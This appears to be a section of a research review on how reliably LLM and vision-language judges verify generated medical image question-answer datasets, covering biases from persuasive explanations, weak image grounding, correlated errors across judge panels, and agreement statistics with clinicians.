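The instruction to be conservative worked best on average, but most of the gain came from two models. It raised the share of wrong answers rejected from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3-4B and from 26% to 48% for Gemma 3-12B. The other eight judges gained about two points on average.

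Even for Gemma 3-12B, the instruction only reversed the shift in criterion. The model also rejected 25% of correct answers, up from 10%, and its discriminability stayed at 0.64. A developer could get the same result by requiring a higher score.

When Gemini 3 Flash worked out an answer first, it rejected 37% of wrong answers instead of 31%, with almost no extra rejections of correct ones. Summarizing the explanation led Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B to reject more wrong answers, but led Gemma 3-12B and Gemma 3-27B to reject fewer. Nothing helped GPT-5.4 mini much, and it rejected between 13% and 15% of wrong answers throughout.

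The prompt told the judges to output only their verdict, so they could not write an answer or a summary first. Letting them do so might work better. In a separate test, six open-weight judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. Explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 14 without the reasoning.

### Seeing the image and using it

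The judges did get useful information from the images. When Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 judges, the gap between the rejection rates for wrong and correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. A judge could still accept a wrong answer because it misread the image, or because it read the image correctly but didn't use that information.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took a correct response to a question about an image and changed one visual detail, such as a colour or a count, while leaving the reasoning fluent. The judge scored both versions and answered the visual question directly. If the judge answered correctly but failed to score the correct version higher, it had apparently seen the detail but not used it in scoring.

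Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of cases, and in more than half of those it had answered the visual question correctly. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, failed in 23.5% of cases, and in 60% of those it had answered correctly. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so the second figure for each model is probably somewhat too high.

Both judges did better when the altered response also contained bad reasoning. They seem to rely on faults in the text, which a fluent response lacks. Both judges are small models, and the study includes no medical images. Still, the result fits Jin and colleagues' finding that medical verifiers often gave wrong verdicts about location even when the prompt supplied the relevant coordinate.

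Detail, like fluency, can mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often prefer the more informative of two answers even when they can recognize that it conflicts with the image. The paper's remedy, BIRCH, has the judge first correct the answers against the image, then compare each one with the corrected version. This reduced the bias by up to 17% and improved performance by up to 9.8%.

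This preference could matter for multiple-choice items because Wang and colleagues found that the correct option in medical question sets is sometimes noticeably longer or more detailed than the others. If a generator writes the option it marks as correct in that way, the verifier may favor that option even when it is wrong and a shorter one is right.

### Testing a judge by editing the image

One way to test whether a judge uses an image is to edit the image so that a false statement about it becomes true, then see whether the verdict changes. As with swapped images, an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the judge ignored the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that the edit may never have affected how the judge read the image.

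They gave nine judges two tests. The editing test counts how often the verdict changes after a meaningful edit, minus how often it changes when the image is merely saved again. The detection test uses the original image and counts how often the judge scores a correct piece of reasoning above a copy with one false visual detail. Under the study's assumptions, the share of edits that a judge misses, although it could read the original detail, is

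$$\text{missed edits} = \text{detection score} - \text{editing score} - \text{changes after re-saving}$$

Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average detection score of 0.87 and an editing score of 0.70. Re-saving the image accounts for about 0.03 of the difference, and missed edits account for the remaining 0.14. On the two larger datasets, only about half of the edits to details the typical judge could otherwise read affected its verdict.

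The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 school science questions. It detected every false detail in the original images but scored zero on the editing test. The scoring may partly explain this, since a judge's underlying score can change without changing its decision to accept or reject.

The study covers charts, visual illusions, mathematics and science questions, but no medical images. The problem could well be worse in medicine, where a realistic edit might be a faint shadow that the judge can't detect. When the judge doesn't account for an edit, it's also unclear whether it failed to detect the change or detected it but gave more weight to the text.

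Blank images have a related weakness as a test, because the four commercial judges in the study reacted more to a missing image than to one with the wrong content. They changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank and 57% of the time when it was the wrong one.

### Position, length and authorship

Judges that compare two answers often favour one position. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, the average judge favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. When the criterion was truthfulness, judges chose the first answer both before and after the two were swapped in 13.1% of comparisons, and the second answer both times in only 2.4%.

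Position bias varies greatly between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the rate at which a judge picks one position is from 50% on MT-Bench, a set of text conversations. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B.

Training can reduce this position bias. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, trained a judge for images and text that initially chose the first response about twice as often as the second. They rewarded it for choosing the same response after the two swapped places, which brought its choices of first and second close to even. A developer who can't retrain the judge can run each comparison in both orders and discard those where the judge picks a different response.

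The effect of length varies more from judge to judge. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them 2.0 points less. On average, the judges favoured them 4.7 points more than people did.

Self-preference is harder to measure because a strong model's own answers may deserve a high rank, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, deals with this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give it, after correcting for position. If the model ranks its answer first and the outside judges rank it third on average, the bias is two places. A model is not counted as biased for ranking its own answers highly if the outside judges do too.

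One form of this problem is that models tend to accept their own wrong answers about medical images. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), telling a judge whose answer it is assessing can also bias it in either direction, so an item should reach the verifier without the generator's name.

### Better at ranking than scoring

Many pipelines keep items that score above a fixed threshold, which works only if a given score means the same thing for every item. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, compared three judges' ratings of 5,717 answers, across 14 kinds of visual task, with human ratings on the same scale of 1 to 5. The judges matched the human rating exactly only 32% to 34% of the time.

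The judge models' scores clustered towards the middle. Answers that people rated 1 received an average of 2.7 from LLaVA-Critic, 3.0 from Phi-4 and 1.9 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answers that people rated 5 received about 4.0 to 4.3. A threshold of 3 could therefore let through many of the worst answers.

The team also calculated how wide a range around each judgment had to be to contain the human rating 90% of the time. On average, it spanned about three of the four points between 1 and 5. Putting answers in roughly the right order is evidently easier than giving each one the right score. On chart questions, LLaVA-Critic's scores followed the human order better than on any other task, with a correlation of 0.51, but the range was still 3.1 points.

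The overall correlations were only 0.30 to 0.46, so "can rank" is still a generous description. Only one person rated each answer, and if that person sometimes gave a 1 to an answer that deserved a 2, some of the clustering would occur even with a perfect judge. LLaVA-Critic's range shrank to 0.7 points on a set of image captions that several people had rated, although that task may also have been easier. The study doesn't cover medical images.

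A developer can use the judge's ranking instead of its scores by keeping a fixed share of the top-ranked items. The developer still has to choose that share, and only a human check of items near the cutoff can show whether it is too large.

### Hiding the explanation

The simplest way to keep a persuasive rationale from swaying the verifier is to withhold it. In JUPE, this increased the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from about 29% to 42%. Judges also rejected more correct answers, but a developer who finds this too strict can lower the threshold without letting the generator's rationale influence which items pass.

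Some datasets include explanations for students to learn from, and these need checking too. A verifier can check them in a separate step after judging the answer, since combining the two is risky. When Cai and colleagues merged each answer and its explanation into one response, the explanation raised six judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 when the two were separate.

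A rubric with several criteria doesn't solve the problem either. When five judges assessed correctness, visual support and explanation quality together, adding a justification still lowered their rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points, compared with 12.8 under the ordinary prompt.

Marking a region of the image, like giving an explanation, can make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. On a set of everyday pictures, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers given without an explanation and 58% of those given with a justification. Adding a red box around the object named in the answer to the justification lowered the rate to 50%. The box located that object correctly, but it was the wrong object for the question. A verifier for medical items should therefore judge the answer before it sees a box that the generator chose to support it.

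Captions and reports are harder to hide, because the verifier needs them to check whether the source text supports the answer key. One option is to have the verifier describe the image before reading the text. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this on 499 non-medical pictures of unusual scenes, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of the questions correctly when it got the picture and sentence together, and 84.2% when one call described the picture and a second call compared the description with the sentence.

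Hiding the sentence accounted for only part of that gain. With the same two calls but the sentence visible from the start, GPT-5.1 still reached 63.7%. Hiding it improved four of the other five models by 3 to 8 points and made Kimi-K2.5 about 5 points worse.

Kumar, Feng and Tang found smaller gains when they had an untrained model describe the images and check each claim before scoring. Its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. These tests also didn't include medical images.

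The benefit also depends on which model wrote the text. When Lai and Huang used false sentences by GPT-4o instead of Gemini on 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 answered 68% correctly even when given the picture and sentence together. Three other models did better with both together than with the two-step method, so a team would need to test both methods with its own verifier and source texts before choosing.

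## Do repeated runs or several models catch more errors?

A common way to deal with an unreliable verifier is to run one model several times, or run several models, and keep only the items on which they agree. This works if errors vary from one run or model to the next, but if the same wrong item passes every time, the extra checks add computation without catching the error.

### Asking one model repeatedly

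The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which used it to get better answers from a single language model. The researchers sampled 40 worked solutions and chose the most common final answer, instead of taking the model's most likely solution. One example asks how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bike trip if he stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The most likely solution left out the last 15 miles and gave 40 miles. Two sampled solutions used different reasoning to reach the right answer, 25. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

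Self-consistency relies on the idea that different lines of reasoning can reach the same right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that, on GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed was highly correlated with accuracy, and they suggested using that share to measure the model's uncertainty.

Dataset filters apply the idea in two ways:

- **Repeated solutions:** A model answers the finished question several times without seeing the key, and the pipeline keeps the item if most of the answers match the key.
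- **Repeated verdicts:** A verifier sees the item with its key, decides several times whether the key is right, and the pipeline keeps the item if the verdicts agree.

Both measure stability, meaning how reliably the model gives the same output. A stable model can still repeat the same error, such as mistaking a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung every time.

A verifier with the average acceptance rates of the small models that Jin and colleagues tested would gain little from repeated verdicts. If every run were an independent draw, five runs would give these results:

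| Rule | Wrong items accepted | Correct items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 71% | 81% |
| At least three acceptances in five runs | 85% | 95% |
| Five acceptances in five runs | 18% | 35% |

A majority vote makes this verifier worse at catching errors, because the verifier usually accepts and voting makes its usual verdict more common. Requiring five acceptances catches most wrong items but loses about two-thirds of the correct ones. Real runs are also unlikely to be independent. If the verifier gave each item the same verdict every time, all three rows would be identical. A developer can check this by rerunning the verifier on a few hundred items and counting how many verdicts change.

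### When agreement is a sign of correctness

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected, with 50 samples for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition. These are the GPQA results for two OpenAI models from 2025:

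| Model | Majority answer right, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer right on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |

Keeping only the high-agreement questions raised accuracy by 14 points for the mini model with reasoning, but by only 4 points for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's repeated runs agreed most often, so their agreement was the weakest indicator of whether an answer was correct.

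Agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). The number of possible answers probably explains part of the difference. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so two wrong answers rarely match by chance. Wrong answers often match when a question has four options, and always match when it is yes-or-no. Most medical VQA items are therefore poorly suited to this check.

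Ding also found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain option positions. Shuffling the options between runs removes that source of false agreement, but a model that is wrong about the subject can still repeat its wrong answer. The study included no images.

### The arithmetic of a unanimous panel

Different models should make more varied mistakes than one model does. Suppose three judges each accept 40% of wrong items and reject 10% of good ones, and an item must pass all three. If their errors are independent, the share of wrong items that pass is

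$$0.4^3 = 0.064$$

or 6.4%, and the share of good items that survive is

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

or about 73%.

Now suppose that 30% of the wrong items fool every judge, perhaps because the key names a diagnosis that looks right at first glance. Each judge still accepts 40% of wrong items overall, so it must accept one in seven of the others. If those remaining errors are independent, the share that passes all three is

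$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.302$$

or about 30%. The table applies both cases to 1,000 items, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Wrong items kept | Good items kept | Wrong share of the kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Three judges, independent errors | 6 | 656 | 1.0% |
| Three judges, 30% of wrong items fool all | 30 | 656 | 4.4% |

If the judges share errors, the two extra judges remove 10 wrong items and 154 good ones. Fewer good items would be lost if the judges also tended to reject the same good items.

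Each judge has the same error rates in both cases, so a developer cannot find out which case applies by testing the judges one at a time. The developer has to count the wrong items that all the judges accept.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

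$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

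All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If false acceptances were this correlated in the three-judge example, roughly a fifth of the wrong items would pass instead of 6.4%.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but this happened on only 319 items. Requiring unanimity therefore selects better items but leaves far fewer of them. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

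Majority votes add equally little on medical text. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0%, while the best single model scored 88.3%. Even the best possible committee, chosen using the correct answers, scored only 89.4%.

Models from different companies also share mistakes on medical images. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real patient cases, nearly all with X-rays or other scans. Clinicians graded the answers against what had happened to each patient. In 11 cases, all seven systems failed. If each system had failed just as often but independently of the others, this would have happened in about six cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed a second fracture.

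On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems picked the same wrong option. This probably overstates how often systems usually make the same mistake, because Sharma and colleagues chose cases they expected to mislead models and took several of the wrong options from answers the systems had given when no options were provided.

### Does a verifier from another family help?

The evidence supports the common advice to choose a verifier from a different model family than the generator, but the benefit is modest. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data from online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, three judges from one family would be worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families about 1.8.

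*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models with the same developer or base architecture made more similar errors. Accurate models made more similar errors too, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may reduce each judge's errors but make the remaining errors overlap more. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models gave the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

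The gains that Lu and colleagues reported for verifiers from other model families may understate the benefit of using an unrelated model. They counted a base model and its further-trained version as separate families, so some of their "cross-family" pairs were closely related.

A panel also needs a balance of model families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 vision-language models, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family, on questions about everyday photographs. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model scored 79% but the panel's vote scored 0%, because related models made the same errors and outvoted the best model. Giving each family one vote would reduce this problem.

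### ThoughtMed-1M

*A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* describes a full dataset checked by a panel of models that had to agree unanimously. The dataset, ThoughtMed-1M, has 1,018,472 question-answer pairs about images from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and figure1.com, where clinicians discuss cases. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote each pair from an image and the case text, and MedGemma-27B revised the pairs. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 then voted on them, so only two of the three votes came from models that had no part in writing the pairs.

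The team reports the counts for each stage only in a flowchart, and the text does not give the number of pairs that the vote removed. The test set allows a rough guess. The same generation method produced 2,158 test pairs from 120 newer cases, about 18 per case, while the filtered training set has about 15 per case. If the test pairs did not go through the vote and the cases were similar, revision and voting removed a little under a fifth of the training pairs.

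The team does not state whether the three voters received the image or only text. This matters because the dataset uses only the first frame of each Radiopaedia image series, while the case text describes the whole examination. A question about a tumour visible only on another slice would match the text but not the image. The generator's instructions forbid such questions, but a voter without the image could not catch a violation. The voters judged factual correctness, valid clinical reasoning and diagnostic appropriateness, all of which a model could assess from text alone.

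To compare candidate generators before mass production, ten radiology clinicians rated about 200 pairs from each of four models, all based on the same 20 cases. ChatGPT 5.2 scored highest, with 8.05 out of 10. The team reports no clinician review of the pairs that passed or failed the vote. Clinicians later rated answers by a model trained on the dataset, but those ratings are weak evidence of how many of the dataset's answer keys are correct.

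The paper is also inconsistent about rejected pairs. According to the methods section, the team discarded every pair without three votes. But the caption of the overview diagram describes a second vote on pairs that needed changes, so some wrong pairs could be accepted the second time. Outsiders cannot check the dataset because the team has paused its release while it seeks permission to use material from the two websites.

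### Agreement after discussion

Some medical AI systems imitate a hospital team meeting by having models discuss a case before they decide. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested six such systems on 14,400 cases from six sets of medical questions. Within each system, one model played every role, from specialist to chair, so the audit tested discussion but not the mixing of different model families.

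The next table compares each model working alone with its average over the six systems, on the same 100 or so questions with fixed options:

| Model | PathVQA: alone | PathVQA: in discussion | VQA-RAD: alone | VQA-RAD: in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 81% | 69% | 75% |
| GLM-4.6V | 79% | 74% | 82% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 75% | 76% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67% | 64% | 61% | 68% |
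| Average | 76% | 73% | 72% | 73% |

Discussion lowered accuracy slightly for all four models on PathVQA. On VQA-RAD, it helped the two weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. With so few questions, many of these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general benefit.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash check the discussions for ten kinds of failure. It flagged decisions that relied on a speaker's role instead of the evidence in 45% of PathVQA cases and 48% of VQA-RAD cases. In 36% of VQA-RAD cases, a participant misread basic facts of the case, for example by describing a lesion that was not there. The final decision overrode a correct minority in 7% of VQA-RAD cases.

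These rates are probably too high. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures that Gemini had flagged across all six question sets and disagreed with 48. They also found 6 failures among 200 steps that Gemini had passed.

Discussion can make agreement worthless. In one PathVQA case, a participant first chose the correct option but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the picture as a view of an operation. The others built on that description, and eventually every participant supported the wrong option. A pipeline can avoid this by giving every judge the image and recording each verdict before any judge sees another's.

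### Losing hard and rare items

A filter that requires agreement removes hard questions along with wrong ones. Suppose a pipeline asks a model each question five times and keeps the question if at least three answers match the key. If every key is correct, and the model gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, the filter keeps 99% of the easy questions and 16% of the hard ones. The share of hard questions in an evenly split set would fall from 50% to 14%.

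The filter can even pass wrong answer keys more often than right ones. Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly in 30% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 70%. If the generator made that mistake too, the item has an 84% chance of passing, compared with 16% if its key were right.

Mathematics datasets show the same loss of hard questions. *DART-Math* (2024) examined MetaMathQA, a training set that keeps only solutions whose answers match the key. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection but accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions in the finished set.

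Requiring every model on a panel to approve an item can remove a whole diagnosis from a set of medical questions. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, showed five open models 432 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax. Lingshu-7B detected 67% of the cases and MedGemma-4B detected 38%, but HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected none. If either of the last two models were included, the panel would probably reject nearly every item that correctly identified a pneumothorax. Both models would also tend to accept items that wrongly ruled one out. Huang and colleagues' main verifier was a much larger version of Qwen2.5-VL, which may not have this weakness.

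Questions about rare diagnoses are also at risk of rejection because models tend to choose the common diagnosis instead. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) includes a radiology question, given as text, about blocked arteries in the lung. The correct answer in the key was a tumour embolism, in which fragments of a tumour cause the blockage, but most models chose an ordinary blood clot. The text lacked the detail needed to tell the two apart, so rejecting that version would be reasonable. But a filter would also reject a question with a decisive image if the models did not use the image and chose the common diagnosis.

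*HalluCXR* (2026) measured the trade-off between fabricated and omitted findings for six models that reported on chest X-rays. Counting a finding as present if even one model reported it gave a fabrication rate of 33% and an omission rate of 12%. Requiring three models to report it cut fabrications to 5% but raised omissions to 53%. Giving more weight to models whose confidence better matched their accuracy gave 10% fabrications and 36% omissions.

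Filtering doesn't always make a dataset easier. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which built pairs of outputs for testing judges of AI agents, filtering raised the share of labels that matched the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. The annotators' confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the remaining pairs were apparently about as hard for people as the full set, though they may have been easier for models.

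For training data, keeping doubtful items can be better than losing hard ones. *SPARQ* (2025) found that generated mathematics problems that a model rarely solved were more likely to be faulty, yet training on them did not reduce performance. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained judge models on visual questions, treating the most common of 16 sampled answers as correct. These judges improved more than judges trained only on samples that matched the known answers, partly because the majority method kept more questions. Wrong answer keys are more harmful in a test set, because each one causes correct answers to be marked as errors.

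Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing which items a clinician should review than which to delete. A team that can't arrange that review can at least compare how common each diagnosis is before and after filtering, which would reveal a loss as large as the one for pneumothorax.

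## How closely do judges agree with clinicians?

Researchers usually validate a judge by having clinicians assess some of the same answers and counting how often their verdicts match. A judge can agree with clinicians often and still have a high false acceptance rate, as happened with Wu and colleagues' summaries of changes between X-rays.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three language models answer questions that patients might ask about their radiology reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 3, and radiologists settled a final score for 1,200 of them. This table counts a 3 as acceptance and anything lower as rejection:

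| | Radiologists accepted | Radiologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 1,067 | 12 |
| Judge rejected | 99 | 22 |

The judge agreed with the radiologists on 1,089 answers (91%). A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with them on 97%, because they rated only 34 answers inadequate. This judge accepted 12 of those 34 (35%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

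$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts. The expected share, p_e, is what would result if the judge and the radiologists kept their overall acceptance rates but decided independently of each other. The judge accepted 89.9% of the answers and the radiologists 97.2%, so by chance both would accept 87.4% and both would reject 0.3%. This gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.908 - 0.877}{1 - 0.877} \approx 0.25$$

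on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1, the statistic that Shin and colleagues use, is about 0.89 on the same counts.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of items that are inadequate. If half of the 1,200 had been inadequate and the judge had kept the same error rates, raw agreement would have fallen to 78% but kappa would have risen to 0.56. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the false acceptance and false rejection rates are more useful to a developer.

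### Clinicians disagree too

A judge can't agree perfectly with clinicians who disagree with each other. How much clinicians disagree depends on the task. The two radiologists in Fytas and colleagues' study, for example, agreed much more closely on reports than on X-rays.

Clinicians also differ on questions with several defensible answers. In a test led by Beijing Friendship Hospital, more than 400 doctors scored five models' advice on real cases, and their ratings varied with seniority and region. A member of the research team gives the example of chest pain, for which a cardiologist first suspects coronary disease, while a lung specialist thinks of a blood clot in the lung. AI judges ranked a different model first than the doctors did, according to a newspaper report, 北京日报's *首次大模型医学诊断能力测评在京完成* (2026).

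Four projects from 2026 report agreement both among people and between people and a judge:

- *RadJEPA* (2026) used three language models to compare 500 generated radiology reports with reference reports.
- *IMCBench* (2026) used a jury of models to rate 35 conversations about medical images.
- *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026) compared a judge's preferences between pairs of outputs with those of two radiologists, on 50 cases.
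- *BrainTRACE* (2026) had a judge and two neuroradiologists assess 60 steps of reasoning by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-30B about brain tumours.

All the figures are kappas. Those marked "weighted" give partial credit for near misses on a scale.

| Study | What they assessed | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RadJEPA* | Report quality (weighted) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| *IMCBench* | Safety (weighted) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
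| *IMCBench* | Accuracy (weighted) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| *Rethinking Patient Education* | Preferred output | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| *BrainTRACE* | Quality of reasoning (weighted) | 0.82 | 0.65 and 0.74 |
| *BrainTRACE* | Critical errors | 0.77 | 0.48 and 0.55 |

The *IMCBench* jury reached these figures only after the team improved its rubric. Before that, the jury's kappas were 0.56 for safety and 0.42 for accuracy. If the team improved and tested the rubric on the same 35 conversations, the later figures are too favourable.

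The *BrainTRACE* judge missed about half of the critical errors that two neuroradiologists found, but both agreed with every critical error it flagged. The published rates imply that the judge flagged 15 steps, while the neuroradiologists flagged 31 and 28. The neuroradiologists spent about an hour each, or a minute per step, so they may have missed some critical errors too.

A judge may agree with clinicians as often as they agree with each other and still be less accurate than they are. Researchers often compare the judge with a consensus, which is more reliable than any one clinician. Suppose three clinicians and a judge are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Any two clinicians will agree 82% of the time, but the judge will agree with the majority of the three 88% of the time. The judge will seem better than the clinicians even though it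 is equally accurate.

This may partly explain the results of VeriFact, a system that checks statements in hospital summaries against patient records. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), reports that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' settled verdict on up to 92.7% of statements. The clinicians agreed with one another on 67% to 89%, depending on the kind of statement.

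### Marking answers against a reference

Judges do fairly well when they have the correct answer. The *RadImageNet-VQA* team used Mistral Large, a language model, to mark free-text answers about CT and MRI scans. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, but no image. Two reviewers, who knew neither the judge's verdicts nor which model had written each answer, checked a sample of 380:

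| | Agreement on anatomy | Agreement on pathology | Kappa, both tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 94% | 81% | 0.73 |
| Reviewer 2 | 94% | 77% | 0.71 |

The team reports overall agreement of 90.6%, which would require about three-quarters of the sample to be anatomy questions. An even split would average about 87%.

Even when a judge can see the reference, matching disease names is harder than matching body part names. For example, a judge has to recognize that the dataset's label "osseous disruption" can describe a fracture. The reviewers were unsure about 6% of answers, and the team counted these as incorrect, so some of the disagreement may reflect the reviewers' uncertainty.

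*Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3-70B as the judge for 1,933 cases from Eurorad, a library of radiology case reports. The tested models read a written history and description of the images, then suggested three diagnoses, and the judge checked whether the published diagnosis was among them. It agreed with radiologists on 123 of 140 responses, or 88%. Three radiologists all rated another 20 responses and agreed with each other on every one, although with so small a sample the true agreement rate could be as low as 83%.

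Kim and colleagues widened the error margins on the models' scores to allow for the judge's mistakes, but they don't report how many of its 17 errors were false acceptances, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The judge, Llama-3-70B, was also one of the tested models and came first among the open ones. It was shown the correct diagnosis, which should limit any preference for its own answers, but the validation doesn't test for such a preference.

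In Shin and colleagues' study, the judge had the radiology report instead of a stored answer. On the full three-point scale, it agreed with the radiologists' final scores 90.5% of the time. Shin and colleagues also report a "critical miss rate" of 0.17%, meaning the judge gave the top score to a seriously wrong answer in 2 of 1,200 cases. But only five of the 1,200 answers were seriously wrong, so the judge missed two out of five. With so few cases, its true miss rate on such answers could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

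The final scores weren't independent of the judge either. Three radiologists first scored the answers without seeing its verdicts. They and a senior colleague then settled disputed cases with access to the judge's scores and reasons, and adopted its reasoning in about 90% of those cases. This had little effect on overall agreement, because the judge had already agreed with each radiologist 89% to 90% of the time. But even a few changed scores could considerably alter the judge's false acceptance rate, which is based on only 34 inadequate answers.

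The judge's explanation helped in at least one case. A report described four broken ribs, but GPT-4o mini told the patient that there were no serious fractures. The three radiologists had scored this answer 2, 3 and 3. After reading the judge's explanation, they all lowered their scores to 1.

These results probably apply to other kinds of scans. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna and Wilkens, 2026) found that carefully chosen general models judged reports well across several imaging methods and body regions.

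### Where agreement on clinical text breaks down

Judging is harder when the quality of a text matters as well as its facts. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight judges on German hospital documents that experts had already assessed. For each of three formats, the team chose a judge that matched the experts well and calculated what would change if it replaced them:

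| Format | Effect of replacing the experts |
|---|---|
| Score one text on a scale | 57% of ratings changed |
| Choose the better of two texts | 42% of winners changed |
| Find errors in a patient letter | 10% of major and critical errors missed |

Individual experts also differ from their panel's median, so some of the changed ratings don't indicate poor judging. But the judge tended to overrate report summaries, scoring them more than a full point too high for brevity and also too high for accuracy.

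When comparing discharge summaries, experts preferred the human-written one 85% of the time, while the judge preferred it 66% of the time. All six judges were biased towards machine-written text. This bias matters less for a verifier that checks only generated questions, but it could distort a comparison between generated questions and ones written by clinicians.

The error-finding judge missed 10% of errors but raised many false alarms. Other combinations of model and prompt missed far more, up to 87% for MedGemma-27B. A version of the best judge that reasoned before answering raised fewer false alarms but missed 38% of errors under the same prompt.

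Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges diverge most from experts where the experts are unanimous. That result depends on their measure, which compares the spread of ratings and heavily penalises any deviation when all the experts gave the same rating. On simpler measures, the judges did somewhat better on items with more expert agreement. Their audit is therefore weak evidence that judges do worst when experts agree.

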